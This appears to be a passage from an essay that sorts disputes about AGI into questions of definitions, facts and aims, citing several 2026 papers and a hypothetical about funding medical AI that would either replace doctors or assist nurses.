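| Were the language models of 2023 AGI? | Words | Agreement on how much skill AGI requires |
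| Must AGI learn as efficiently as people do? | Words | A decision to judge either the learning or the result |
| Does a known mechanism rule out intelligence? | Words | Nothing that a machine could do |
| Will new abilities affect the economy within months or over decades? | Facts | Records of adoption and output in many industries |
| Will AI research accelerate itself without people? | Facts | Measurements inside AI companies |
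| Should AI replace workers or assist them? | Aims | Evidence about costs and results, plus a choice about what matters |
| Does the field need a single goal? | Aims | Partly a comparison of how focused and varied fields progress |

Disputes over what "AGI" means can have consequences, since a contract or a law may depend on the word. Agreeing on a definition can settle these disputes, but it doesn't change how fast hospitals adopt AI.

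People would still disagree about aims even if they agreed on definitions and facts. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, says he was wrong to have dismissed AGI as a distraction from making models useful. Even if he is right that general systems have arrived, it is still an open question whether researchers should make them more general or more helpful to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that copying people is too narrow an aim for machines that could do better at particular tasks. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls on researchers and funders to explain why general intelligence is valuable instead of assuming that it is.

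Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on AI in medicine. It could fund a system that does everything a doctor does, or tools that help nurses in places with few doctors. With better forecasts, it would know how soon each might work and what each might cost, but it would still have to decide whether it would rather replace scarce doctors or make existing staff more capable. Patients and nurses might have views on that too.
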